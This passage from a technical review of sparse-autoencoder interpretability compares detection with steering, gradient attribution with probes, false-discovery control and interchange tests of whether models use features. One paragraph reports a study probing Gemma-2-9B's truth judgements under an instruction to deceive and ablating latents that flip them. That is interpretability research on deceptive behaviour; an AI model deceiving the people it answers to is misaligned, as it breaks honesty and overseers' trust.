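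*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) compared detection and steering in 20 tasks, each pairing one of 17 concepts with a layer of Gemma-2-9B. AI agents searched the 131,072 latents at that layer for the best one for the concept. They wrote test sentences, saw which latents responded, and submitted one. The benchmark then measured how well that latent detected the concept in held-out texts and how much of the concept steering with it added to the output. The steering score runs from 0 to 100 and subtracts the higher of two baseline scores, one from the unedited model and one from steering with a random direction of equal length. For Portuguese at layer 9, four agents' submissions scored as follows.

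| Submitted by | Average rank by activation on Portuguese text | AUROC | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (same latent as the expert reference) | 13 | 1.000 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 643 | 1.000 | 88.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 71 | 0.958 | 84.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | over 30,000 | 0.71 | 0 |

Sol's latent steered about as well as the reference, but it was not among the hundred most active latents, so a team that edited only those would have missed it. Its small lead over the reference is not meaningful, because Tan and colleagues tuned the steering strength for the agents' latents but kept it fixed for the reference.

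The latents from Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna produced no Portuguese on any of the six prompts shown in the paper. These latents were also poor detectors of Portuguese, though Tan and colleagues present the result as correlation without causal influence. In Opus 5's own tests, its latent activated more strongly on an English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81), and the other three were inactive on an ordinary Portuguese passage about rain.

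The reference latents are better evidence of a gap between detection and steering. Across all 20 tasks, they separated the texts almost perfectly, with an average AUROC of about 0.995, but their average steering score was only 57.75. The AUROC is somewhat inflated because the same texts had helped to select most of these latents. The best agent averages were an AUROC of about 0.965 and a steering score of 31.47.

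### Predicting the effect of an edit

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, work out exactly how association and effect can differ. Let H be the model's activations on a prompt, F(H) an output such as the log-probability of the right answer, and Δ(H) the edit, so that the edited activations are H + Δ(H). The gradient ∇F(H) lists how fast the output rises as each entry of H increases. The intervention attribution multiplies the edit by the gradient, entry by entry, adds up the results, and averages over prompts:

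α(Δ) = E[Δ(H)ᵀ∇F(H)]

(This α is a predicted effect, not the steering strength α used earlier.) Suppose F is the log-probability of "see now", and its gradient on the chest-pain note is (0.1, 0.05, 0). F then rises by 0.6×0.1 + 0.8×0.05 = 0.1 per unit along the danger direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Adding three units should therefore raise the log-probability by 0.3, which multiplies the probability by about 1.35. Zeroing the danger latent, which is 5 on this note, should lower the log-probability by 0.5. A single backward pass, the same calculation used in training, gives the whole gradient, so researchers can estimate the effect of every latent in the dictionary without running any of the edits.

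To compare this with association, Guo and colleagues fit a straight line that predicts the output from the feature's strength on unedited prompts. If the slope of the line is β, the probe-implied change is

ρ(Δ) = β × (the average change that the edit makes to the feature's strength)

This probe predicts the model's own output. A probe for whether the patient was really in danger is less directly related to the output, because the assistant's output may not reflect that danger at all.

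### What recorded activations leave open

Suppose activations have only two entries, and researchers record two notes. The first has activation (1, 1) and output 1, and the second has activation (3, 1) and output 3. Along the direction d = (0.6, 0.8), the feature's strength is 1.4 on the first note and 2.6 on the second. The feature tracks the output perfectly, with a slope of 2/1.2, or about 1.67. But many different models could have produced these records:

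| Output as a function of the activation (x₁, x₂) | Outputs on the two notes | Change implied by the probe | Actual effect of adding d |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 and 3 | +1.67 | +0.6 |
| x₁ + 5(x₂ − 1) | 1 and 3 | +1.67 | +4.6 |
| x₁ − 2(x₂ − 1) | 1 and 3 | +1.67 | −1.0 |

The two notes differ only in the first entry, but the edit also changes the second. The records contain no information about what the second entry does, so no correlation, significance test or probe computed from them can show its effect.

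Guo and colleagues prove the general result. Let V be the span of the differences between observed activations. If the average edit has any component outside V, the same records are compatible with every value of α(Δ), positive or negative. The proof assumes that adding a linear term to a possible output function gives another possible output function. The table's second and third models come from the first in this way.

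In the experiments, more than 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside V, largely because the design compares prompts in groups of at most eleven. The differences among eleven prompts span at most ten dimensions, while the activation at even one position has between 768 and 4,096 entries in these models. A larger and more varied set of prompts would span more. The result also does not limit someone who can run the model and compute its gradient.

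### Three sources of disagreement

Even when an edit stays inside V, the probe can be wrong. Guo and colleagues show that the gap always splits into three terms:

ρ(Δ) − α(Δ) = s + c − e

s = ū′ᵀ[cov(H, Y) − Σγ]

c = (v − ū)ᵀγ

e = E[(Δ(H) − ū)ᵀ(∇F(H) − γ)]

Here ū is the average edit, γ is the average gradient, Y is the output that the probe predicts, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The change in activation that usually accompanies the change in the probe's score that the edit causes is v, and ū′ is the edit rescaled so that Σū′ = v.

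The first term, s, is the Stein residual, which comes from curvature. The probe's slope measures how outputs differ across prompts, whereas the gradient is the slope at each prompt. If F(x) = x³ and the observed activations are −1 and 1, the line through the two outputs has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points.

The omitted-variable term, c, arises because other things change along with the feature. Notes with high danger values may also tend to mention an ambulance, so the probe's estimate of danger's effect includes some of the ambulance's effect, while the edit raises only danger. In the table's first model, a one-unit rise in strength usually comes with a change of v = (1.67, 0), but the edit adds (0.6, 0.8). Since the gradient is (1, 0), c is 1.67 − 0.6 = 1.07, which is the entire gap.

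Steering makes the same edit on every prompt, so the edit-gradient covariance, e, is zero. Ablation removes more where the latent is stronger, and the model may also be more sensitive there, so e may not be zero. Suppose the activations are 0 and 2 and F(x) = x²/4. Ablation then makes edits of 0 and −2, and the gradients at those activations are 0 and 1. The average product of edit and gradient is −1, but the probe can capture only the product of their averages, which is −0.5.

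In that example, the gradient overestimates the effect of setting both activations to zero. The edit lowers the output by 0 on one prompt and by 1 on the other, an average of 0.5. The probe predicts this average exactly, but the gradient predicts 1, because the curve is steeper at 2 than it is on average between 2 and 0. Which of the two predicts better in a real network therefore has to be tested.

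### The test on four models

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) at one layer. Their eleven tasks included recalling capitals, finding antonyms, completing patterns and doing arithmetic. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts using FDFI, an importance score that tries to account for correlations between latents, and evaluated them on 1,755 other prompts. They measured the output as the log-probability of the right answer. They compared prompts only with others of the same task, answer and length, because a probe fitted to all the prompts together would mostly pick up differences between answers and lengths.

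In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. FDFI selected 39 latents for this task. Ablating the top-ranked latent raised the probability only to 0.353, even though this edit was four times as large as the next one. Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, so that latent had been lowering the probability of the correct answer. The gradient predicted both changes closely (0.012 and 0.224 in standardised units, against actual changes of 0.015 and 0.201). The example is only an illustration, because it was chosen only from tasks where gradient-based selection had done better.

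Over all the single-latent ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the change far more often than the probe did.

| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Correlation with actual effect, gradient | Correlation with actual effect, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
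| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The probe scores worse than chance because it uses only the prompt's last position. It therefore predicts no change for a latent that is inactive there, and the comparison counts a prediction of zero as wrong. Guo and colleagues also fitted probes to the feature's average over all positions, which almost eliminated the zero predictions. The sign of these probes' predictions still disagreed with the gradient's for 34% to 54% of latents on GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, and for about 16% on Llama. These probes also typically overstated the effect by a factor of 3 to 18. The gradient therefore does better than the probe, but by less than the table suggests. On the Gemma models, the gradient also predicts the sign of an effect much more reliably than its size.

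In the steering tests on the latents with the largest probe coefficients, the gradient was closer than the coefficient to the actual effect in all 380 cases, and the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times too large. But these edits typically changed the answer's probability by less than a tenth of a percent, and a gradient should predict such small changes well.

The gradient estimate is less accurate for larger edits. When the edit was as large as the latent's highest recorded activation, the actual effect differed from the estimate by more than half of the estimate for 4% to 24% of the FDFI-selected latents. At five times that size, this happened for 65% to 74% of them. Zhang and colleagues tested strengths up to five times the maximum, so their sweeps extend well beyond the range where a gradient can replace the real edit.

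The estimated effects of single latents also don't always sum to the effect of editing them together. On a prompt about Italy's most widely spoken language, Guo and colleagues ablated two sets of ten latents. The summed gradient estimates predicted that both edits would raise the probability of "Italian", but the edits lowered it from 0.622 to 0.562 in one case and 0.593 in the other.

Computing a gradient, like editing a feature, requires access to the model's internals, so a hospital that only sends notes to a vendor's system can't do either.

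### Selecting latents by their effect

A team that wants latents with large effects can rank them by the gradient. Guo and colleagues tested rankings in 28 combinations of model and task, counting how often the top-ranked latent had the strongest steering response for its step size. When they pushed each latent by an amount equal to its highest activation, the gradient's top latent was the strongest in 16 combinations and FDFI's in 3, which is about as many as random choice would get. With pushes five times as large, the gradient's count fell to 5. In a separate test on held-out prompts, ablating sets of latents chosen by the gradient had larger effects than ablating sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients in all 28 combinations. The gradient's advantage over FDFI was less certain because its interval included zero.

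*Decodability is Not Causality* similarly reports that the latents best aligned with a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B were mostly not the ones with the largest gradients. Only 22 latents were in the top 200 on both lists. The model judged factual statements "True" or "False" under an instruction to deceive. Ablating 16 latents that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of its answers, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for 16 random ones. Ablating 54 shared latents flipped 27%. When half of the statements were used for the rankings and the other half for the ablations, the gap narrowed, with 12.2% flipped for latents high on both lists and 8.5% for those high only for the probe.

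The probe's ranking did poorly partly because it ignored how active each latent was, and ablating an inactive latent does nothing. Combining the probe's weights with activation levels, without any gradients, produced a set of 16 latents that flipped 17.6% of answers. These ablations did not make the model more honest. Of the 90 answers that the 16 shared latents flipped in a sample of 800, 86 went from "True" to "False", whether or not "False" was correct. Selecting latents by their effect finds ones that change the output, but their names still need checking.

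Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, use a test that needs no gradients. For each latent, they list the 20 tokens that its decoder direction most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the tokens that most activate the latent that are also on this list. For the output score, they steer strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how much more likely the best-placed token on the list becomes:

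S_out = P(steered) − P(unedited), with P = (1 − r/|V|)p

Here p is the token's probability, r is its rank, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. One latent in Gemma-2-2B responds to the word "primary". It has an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero, and strong steering with it only makes the model repeat "school". Another has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produces coherent sentences about hair. Few latents score high on both. Latents with high input scores are mostly in early layers, and those with high output scores are mostly in late ones.

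On the AxBench steering benchmark, Arad and colleagues report that discarding latents with low output scores improves scores two- to threefold over the originally published SAE results. The gains were smaller over their own unfiltered rerun, which scored 0.293 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and 0.387 at layer 31. The strictest filter raised these to 0.546 and 0.470, gains of about 86% and 21%, but the filtered averages cover only the latents that passed the filter. Prompting scored about 1.07 at both layers.

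The output score suits latents that directly promote particular words. A danger latent in a middle layer might affect the urgency level only through several later steps, and would then score low even if its effect were large. For the triage assistant, the gradient of the urgency level is probably a better guide.

Rankings can also be unreliable when researchers steer with several latents at once. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found no ranking method for which steering kept improving as more top-ranked latents were added. Replacing the lower half of a selected set with randomly chosen latents of nearby rank sometimes improved steering.

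### False discoveries among thousands of latents

Searching a whole dictionary can also produce many false positives. Suppose researchers test 32,768 latents for an association with danger at the usual 5% significance level. Even if none were associated with it, about 1,638 would pass by chance.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the share of such false discoveries. Researchers sort the m p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and accept the first k latents. With q = 0.05 and m = 32,768, accepting 100 latents requires all of their p-values to be below about 0.00015. The expected share of false discoveries is at most q if the tests are independent or positively correlated in certain ways. Tests on latents that split or absorb one another's concepts may not meet that condition.

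Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses knockoffs, which are designed to handle correlated features. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent that has the same correlations with the other latents but no connection of its own to the label. Enkhbayar fits one classifier to the originals and the copies together and subtracts the size of each copy's coefficient from the size of the original's, giving W. A latent that adds no information about the label is equally likely to have a positive or a negative W. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to luck. The procedure accepts latents above the smallest threshold t for which

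(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

Enkhbayar tested 512 latents in a small model, Pythia-70M, against the sentiment labels of 4,096 film-review sentences. With q = 0.1, the procedure selected 129 latents. The guarantee is that, averaged over repeated use of the procedure, at most 10% of the selected latents are false. The share in any one set can be higher, so the guarantee does not support the paper's claim that "at most 10%" of these 129 are false. The guarantee also requires the right statistical model of the latents. Enkhbayar treats them as normally distributed, although SAE latents are typically zero on most inputs.

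Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the tested latents are noise or spurious correlations. That doesn't follow, because a real association can be too weak to pass the test. The 512 tested latents were the most active of 32,768, so the search could have missed a latent that responds only to a rare emergency.

Neither procedure measures what an edit would do. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the selected latents are associated with sentiment and may not be causally important. In the Turkish example, FDFI's selection step included a Benjamini–Hochberg correction at q = 0.05. The top-ranked latent passed it easily but did almost nothing when ablated.

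Edits also need a correction for multiple testing. If a team edits 512 latents and keeps every one that has a larger effect than all 20 random directions, about 24 will pass even if none has a specific effect. For a single latent to pass a Benjamini–Hochberg correction over all 512, it would have to beat 10,239 random directions. Using the gradient to shortlist ten latents on one set of notes, then editing only those ten on another set, takes much less compute. A single latent would then have to beat 199 random directions to pass.

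## Does a successful edit show that the model uses the feature?

A latent whose edits beat 199 random directions on fresh notes has a specific effect on the output. But the edit may have set the latent to a value that no ordinary note produces, so the model may not use the latent when it runs unedited. Che and Li avoid this problem by copying natural values between real inputs, and they measure how much of the behaviour transfers with those values.

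### Installation, removal and rescue

The tests start from matched pairs of inputs. For the triage assistant, a pair might be a note about a safe patient, c₀, and a similar note about an endangered patient, c₁. Let Z₀ and Z₁ be the danger feature's values on these notes. Let Y(c, z) be the output on note c when the feature has the value z, counted as 1 for "see now" and 0 for anything else. The natural contrast is the average difference between the two groups of notes without any edit:

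Δ = E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)]

Installation runs the safe patient's note with the feature value from the endangered patient's note, and removal does the reverse. Both are interchanges, and both scores are fractions of the natural contrast:

installation = E[Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

removal = E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ

An installation score of 1 means copying this one value makes the model produce "see now" for safe patients' notes as often as it does for endangered patients' notes.

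Downstream rescue needs two edits in one run. Researchers first edit an earlier layer in a way that changes both the feature and the output. They leave that edit in place and set the feature, at its later layer, back to its original value. If Y(U) is the output after the first edit and Y(U+R) is the output after both,

rescue = E[Y(U+R) − Y(U)] / E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(U)]

A rescue score of 1 means that restoring the feature undoes the whole effect of the earlier edit. Che and Li measure sufficiency by installation, and they measure whether the model uses the feature by the larger of the removal and rescue scores.

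Their main example is abstention, where a model gives no real answer, for instance by saying it doesn't know. In Llama 3.1 8B, they computed a direction by subtracting the average activation on known entities from the average on unknown ones. They tested it on 400 pairs of questions. Llama abstained on 120 of the questions about known entities and 299 of those about unknown ones, a contrast of 179 questions. Installation raised abstentions on known entities from 120 to 280, which is 160/179 of the contrast, or 0.89. Removal lowered abstentions on unknown entities only from 299 to 287, which is 12/179 of the contrast, or 0.07. For rescue, an edit at layer 12 lowered abstentions on unknown entities from 299 to 249, and restoring the direction at layer 15 raised them to 262, which is 13/50 of the drop, or 0.26.

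### The unknown-entity latent

Che and Li then audited two SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B that Ferrando and colleagues had published in 2025. One latent is more active on the names of entities the model knows little about, and the other is more active on familiar ones. The unknown-entity latent separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.745, and steering with it made the model abstain much more often.

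The published steering method adds the latent's direction, scaled to about twice the activation's length, at every token from the entity's name to the end of the prompt. Che and Li repeated this, then ran a second study that edited the activation only at the last token of the name.

| Edit | Tokens edited | Latent's value at the name | Abstention without edit | Abstention with edit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
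| Published steering | Name to end of prompt | About 118 | 33.0% | 79.0% | +46.0 points |
| Natural value | Last token of name | 15.5 | 37.0% | 38.5% | +1.5 points |
| High value | Last token of name | About 117 | 37.0% | 49.0% | +12.0 points |

The natural value is about the 95th percentile of the latent's unedited values, which never went above 31.7 on these questions. The effect of the natural value has a 95% interval of −1.2 to 4.2 points.

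The fair comparison is between 1.5 and 12 points, because those two edits used the same token and the same 400 questions. The published steering used a different sample of 400 questions. At the name, it set the latent to nearly the same value as the high edit did, so most of its extra effect probably came from also editing the later tokens. The size of the steering effect also depends on how the answers are scored. Che and Li used a language model to classify them, and the original keyword rule would have put the steered rate at 92.3%.

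The effect could be roughly proportional to the size of the edit across the whole range. The high edit moves the latent about 112 units above its typical value of 4.8 and gains 12 points, or about 0.11 points per unit. At that rate, the natural edit's 11 units should gain about 1.1 points, close to the 1.5 that Che and Li measured. These numbers therefore don't establish Che and Li's suggestion that such a large edit may work through computations that the latent's natural variation never engages. Even if the effect is proportional, natural values of the latent at this token would account for very little abstention.

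The interchange results also show a small effect. On 148 matched pairs, Gemma's natural contrast was 27.7 percentage points, and installing the unknown-entity latent's value scored 0.122, or about 3.4 points (0.122 × 27.7). Thirteen questions changed from an answer to an abstention and 8 changed the other way, a net change of 5 in 148. The interval on the score runs from −0.098 to 0.341, or about −2.7 to 9.5 points. Removal for the same latent scored 0.073. The known-entity latent scored 0.049 on installation and 0.195 on removal. All four intervals include zero.

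A test with alternative names gave a more precise result. Over 500 pairs of questions, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when the question used an entity's common name ("Battlefield Play4Free") than when it used a rare one ("BFP4F"). Copying the whole activation from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt, at a single layer and token, raised accuracy by 10.6 points. Copying only the known-entity latent's value changed it by −0.2 points (interval −2.0 to 1.6). The information that helps the model was therefore available at that layer and token, but this latent carried little or none of it.

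As a positive control, Che and Li showed that a refusal direction changed the model's behaviour at values within its natural range, so their method can detect such effects.

### Higher scores and opposite asymmetries

One set of features did much better. A model should give "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The nurse", and a lower one after "The nurses". Earlier researchers had labelled SAE latents that affect this choice of verb in Pythia-70M, a small model. Che and Li tested 147 of these latents as one feature set on new nouns, in 232 pairs.

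| Feature | Model | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 agreement latents | Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known–unknown direction | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-entity latent | Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not run |
| Known-entity latent | Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not run |

The agreement scores are an example of strong evidence, but they are not a fair benchmark for a single latent. The edit changes all 147 latents together, across the outputs of all six of the model's blocks, at the token from which the model predicts the verb. The last change comes just before the output. In a related test, random sets of latents matched for size and activity had much smaller effects (0.28 to 0.65 on a scale where the natural contrast is 7.3), so the number of latents alone doesn't explain the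 result. However, the rescue score describes a small effect, because the upstream edit had changed the output by only 1.2 on that scale.

Che and Li tested the Gemma direction and the two Gemma latents for the same concept on the same pairs, and the direction did better on both installation and removal. A weak result for an SAE latent therefore doesn't show that other directions for the concept it is named after would also do poorly.

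Installing the Llama direction at its natural value almost reproduces the behaviour, but removing it changes little. Removing the Gemma direction eliminates more than half of the contrast, but installing it reproduces only about a quarter. Researchers who tested only installation would therefore rank Llama's direction far above Gemma's, while those who tested only removal would rank it far below.

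### Writing a value into the model

Two teams can request the same value for the same latent and still make different edits. An SAE reads a latent's value with its encoder, but researchers usually write the value with its decoder, which has different weights.

For example, suppose the encoder computes the danger latent as x₁ + 0.75x₂ − x₃ and replaces negative results with zero. It then reads 5 on the chest-pain note, (3, 4, 1), and 0 on the ankle note, (1, 0, 4). The danger direction d is still (0.6, 0.8, 0). There are several ways to raise the chest-pain note's value from 5 to 8:

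| Edit | New activation | Value the encoder reads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Add 3d, as in the clamping formula | (4.8, 6.4, 1) | 8.6 |
| Add 2.5d, corrected for the encoder's response | (4.5, 6, 1) | 8 |
| Subtract 3 from the third entry | (3, 4, −2) | 8 |

If later layers use only the first two entries, the last edit doesn't change the output, even though the encoder reads exactly the requested value. The correction can be large in real models. For the unknown-entity latent, adding one unit along the decoder direction raised the encoder's reading by only about 0.28, so Che and Li had to make the edit about 3.5 times as large.

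They compared two ways of writing the agreement latents. The decoder update adds the requested changes along the decoder directions. The encoder-constrained update searches for a change to the activation that makes the encoder output almost exactly the requested values. The encoder-constrained update matched those values far better, but installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56. Removal barely changed (0.95 and 0.98). Later layers take the activation as input, not the encoder's output, so a closer match in the encoder doesn't guarantee a more natural activation.

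Checking only whether the verb preference was right would not have shown this difference, because both updates got it right on about 99% of pairs. The encoder-constrained update's average error in the strength of that preference was about two and a half times the other update's.

### Activations that no prompt produces

An edit can produce an unnatural activation even when each feature value is natural, because it can combine values that never occur together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with activations that fill a circle. If the circle has radius 1 and is centred on zero, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Combining the first number of one with the second number of the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. The paper measured shifts away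 from natural activations for three common types of intervention in language models, including SAE reconstruction.

Such a shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate a unit that is inactive on all natural inputs. In a small network that Grant and colleagues constructed, class A inputs have the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B inputs have (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One later unit computes x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ and outputs zero if the result is negative, so it is inactive on all four. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which makes the inactive unit output 0.5. That unit alone changes the network's answer to A. Steering the other class B input with the same vector also changes the answer to A, but through a unit that one of the class A inputs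 activates without any edit.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove more generally that almost surely no prompt produces the same activation as a steered run. A model has a finite vocabulary and a limited prompt length, so its prompts can produce only a finite number of points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector to one of these points has zero probability of producing exactly another. The proof covers random vectors and differences between averages. Someone could design a vector to match another prompt's activation at one token, but the two runs' activations would almost surely differ at the next.

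Mishra and colleagues tested this on three models with between 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations one token at a time. The algorithm worked on natural activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. They also filled prompts with up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour. With enough examples, the models often behaved as if steered, but their activations were further from the steered activations than the plain prompt's activations were.

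So if steering makes the triage assistant output "see now", it doesn't follow that a note could put the assistant in the same internal state. But the theorem doesn't help much in identifying misleading edits, because it holds for edits of any size. A change of 0.001 also produces an activation that no prompt matches exactly, but is usually harmless. The same reasoning probably applies to most interchanges of a single feature. How later layers respond to an edit matters more than whether a prompt could produce the exact activation.

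### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that an interchange can succeed through a pathway that the model doesn't ordinarily use. In their toy network, an input x produces three hidden values, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first value, h₁, varies with x but doesn't affect the output. They call h₂ dormant because it is always zero, although changing it would change the output.

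Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and copy in a value from a run on x = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2×2 + 1 = 5. Copying the third value, which does carry the signal, would give the same output. The direction works because it combines the first hidden value, which differs between the two inputs but does not affect the output, with the second, which affects the output but is the same for both inputs.

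They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. In the task, a sentence introduces Mary and John and then describes John handing something over, and the model should name Mary as the recipient. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that an interchange along it produces a desired output, in this case the wrong name. A score of 100% means the model on average no longer prefers the right name, and a negative score means it prefers the right name more strongly.

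| What the interchange copies | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, copying the whole activation doesn't help, but copying one direction within it does. Most of that direction's effect depends on a part of it that no later computation uses. In the residual stream, copying the whole activation works, and so does copying one direction with its unused part removed. Makelov and colleagues conclude that this problem is less likely in the residual stream, where Che and Li made their edits.

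In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test for illusions also rejects good directions. They apply it to the toy network's third hidden value, which Makelov and colleagues regard as genuine. Removing the part of that direction that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), which they calculate has only 20% of the original effect. But an interchange along a direction normally requires the direction to have length 1, and their calculation leaves this one shorter. If we rescale it to length 1, it has the full effect. The misleading direction also has the full effect after the same removal and rescaling, so the test can't distinguish the two in this network.

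Wu and colleagues also object that the GPT-2 result is small. The learned direction in the MLP changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of examples, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues prefer the 46.7% figure because several components often contribute to one answer, so a single component can matter without changing the answer alone. That is reasonable when the goal is to find a mechanism, but the share of changed answers matters more for a hospital that wants to correct urgency levels. The two groups also disagree about whether to call such cases illusions. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported example as a discovery about latent structure in the network.

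### Copying the whole activation as a reference

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare the effect of any learned direction with the effect of copying the whole activation. Copying the whole activation involves no training, so its effect depends only on what the network computes at that point. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In the GPT-2 MLP, the learned direction has an effect of 46.7% and the whole activation has an effect of −8%, so the rest would have to contribute about −55%.

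Training can cause such an excess because DAS usually rewards a larger effect without limit. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a DAS direction for the sentiment of film reviews moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Training DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, instead of maximising the effect, removed most of the excess across 14 models. Ordinary DAS also had a larger effect than copying the whole activation at most of the places tested within the networks, including some where copying the whole activation had no significant effect.

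A hospital that trains a danger direction to produce "see now" should therefore also copy whole activations between the same notes. If the direction has a much larger effect than the whole activation, the excess is weak evidence of how the assistant normally works. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that directions computed from class averages, like those Che and Li used for Llama and Gemma, should be less prone to this excess, at least when the differences within pairs all lie along one line.

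### How common are these pathways?

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so switching them off showed exactly which successful edits depended on them. In a task where the model chose between "he" and "she", when DAS was trained with easily visible pathways present, 81% to 100% of its successful edits depended on them. Measuring the distance between edited and natural activations didn't help identify these edits, because on this task edits that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were.

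Liu and Chen restricted later units in unmodified models to their ranges in natural runs and measured how much of each edit's effect disappeared. At most 0.8% of successful standard edits depended heavily on values outside those ranges. This is reassuring only about pathways that push individual units out of range. In the models with planted pathways, the same check caught 80% to 94% of the wrong successes that relied on such values, but at most 2.6% of those in which every unit stayed in range and only the combination was unusual.

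The check also flagged 49 of 154 successful edits in Qwen2.5-7B on a subject–verb agreement task, after the team prevented DAS from using the most obvious directions. Liu and Chen call these cases "candidates" because later layers may compensate when the check restricts other units, which would make the dependence look larger than it is.

### Why removal can miss a feature the model uses

Suppose the assistant has two internal signals for danger, and either one is enough to produce "see now". Installing one signal while the assistant reads a safe patient's note produces the full effect. Removing one while it reads an endangered patient's note changes nothing, because the other remains. If an earlier edit removes both, restoring one rescues the output completely. Installation and rescue therefore score 1 and removal scores 0, although the assistant uses both signals.

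If the assistant needs both signals together, the scores are reversed, with installation at 0, removal at 1, and rescue at 0. Che and Li therefore take the larger of removal and rescue as their measure of use.

Gemma's scores of 0.27, 0.61 and 0.09 look roughly like the case where the model needs several signals. Llama's installation and removal scores fit the case where one signal is enough, but its rescue score of 0.26 is much lower than that explanation predicts. The upstream edit may have disrupted other things that restoring the direction did not repair. Alternatively, later tokens may have already picked up information about the entity before layer 15, in which case removing it from the name at that layer would be too late.

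A model can also compensate for an edit through self-repair, even if it had no second signal before. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues (2023) in which normally inactive components took over when researchers removed another component. Che and Li acknowledge that such compensation could make Llama's removal score of 0.07, and the weak rescue scores in both models, too low. Self-repair can therefore make a used feature look unimportant, which is the opposite of the error from a dormant pathway, where an unused feature can look important.

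### What a null result supports

Joshi and colleagues use the term equivalence class for a set of hypotheses that the available evidence can't tell apart. A removal score near zero leaves a fairly large one. Most of the alternatives suggest a further test:

| Possible reason for a removal score near zero | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The edit didn't produce the requested value | Read the feature again after the edit |
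| The model doesn't use this layer and token for the task | Copy the whole activation there |
| Another signal carries the same information | Run rescue, or remove both signals together |
| Later components compensate | Repeat the edit with later components held at their unedited values |
| The sample is too small | Compare the interval with the smallest effect that would matter |
| The model doesn't use the feature | Rule out the other explanations |

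The alias test supports the fairly strong conclusion that setting the latent to its common-name value at that token recovers little of the gain in accuracy. The edit came close to the requested values, copying the whole activation recovered nearly all of the gain, and the top of the latent's interval was 1.6 points out of 11.2. The test doesn't show that the latent has no role elsewhere, or that the model has no other representation of familiarity.

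The result for the unknown-entity latent is weaker because its intervals are wide and Che and Li did not run rescue on it. Installation could reproduce up to 34% of the natural contrast, and removal could eliminate up to 29%. On this evidence, the latent's natural value at that token cannot account for most of the contrast on its own, but it could make a moderate contribution. Narrowing the installation interval to about ±0.1 would take roughly 700 pairs instead of 148. The same limits apply to null results from steering SAE latents in clinical models, where a study may have only a few dozen missed cases.

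## What do systems with known features reveal about the tests?

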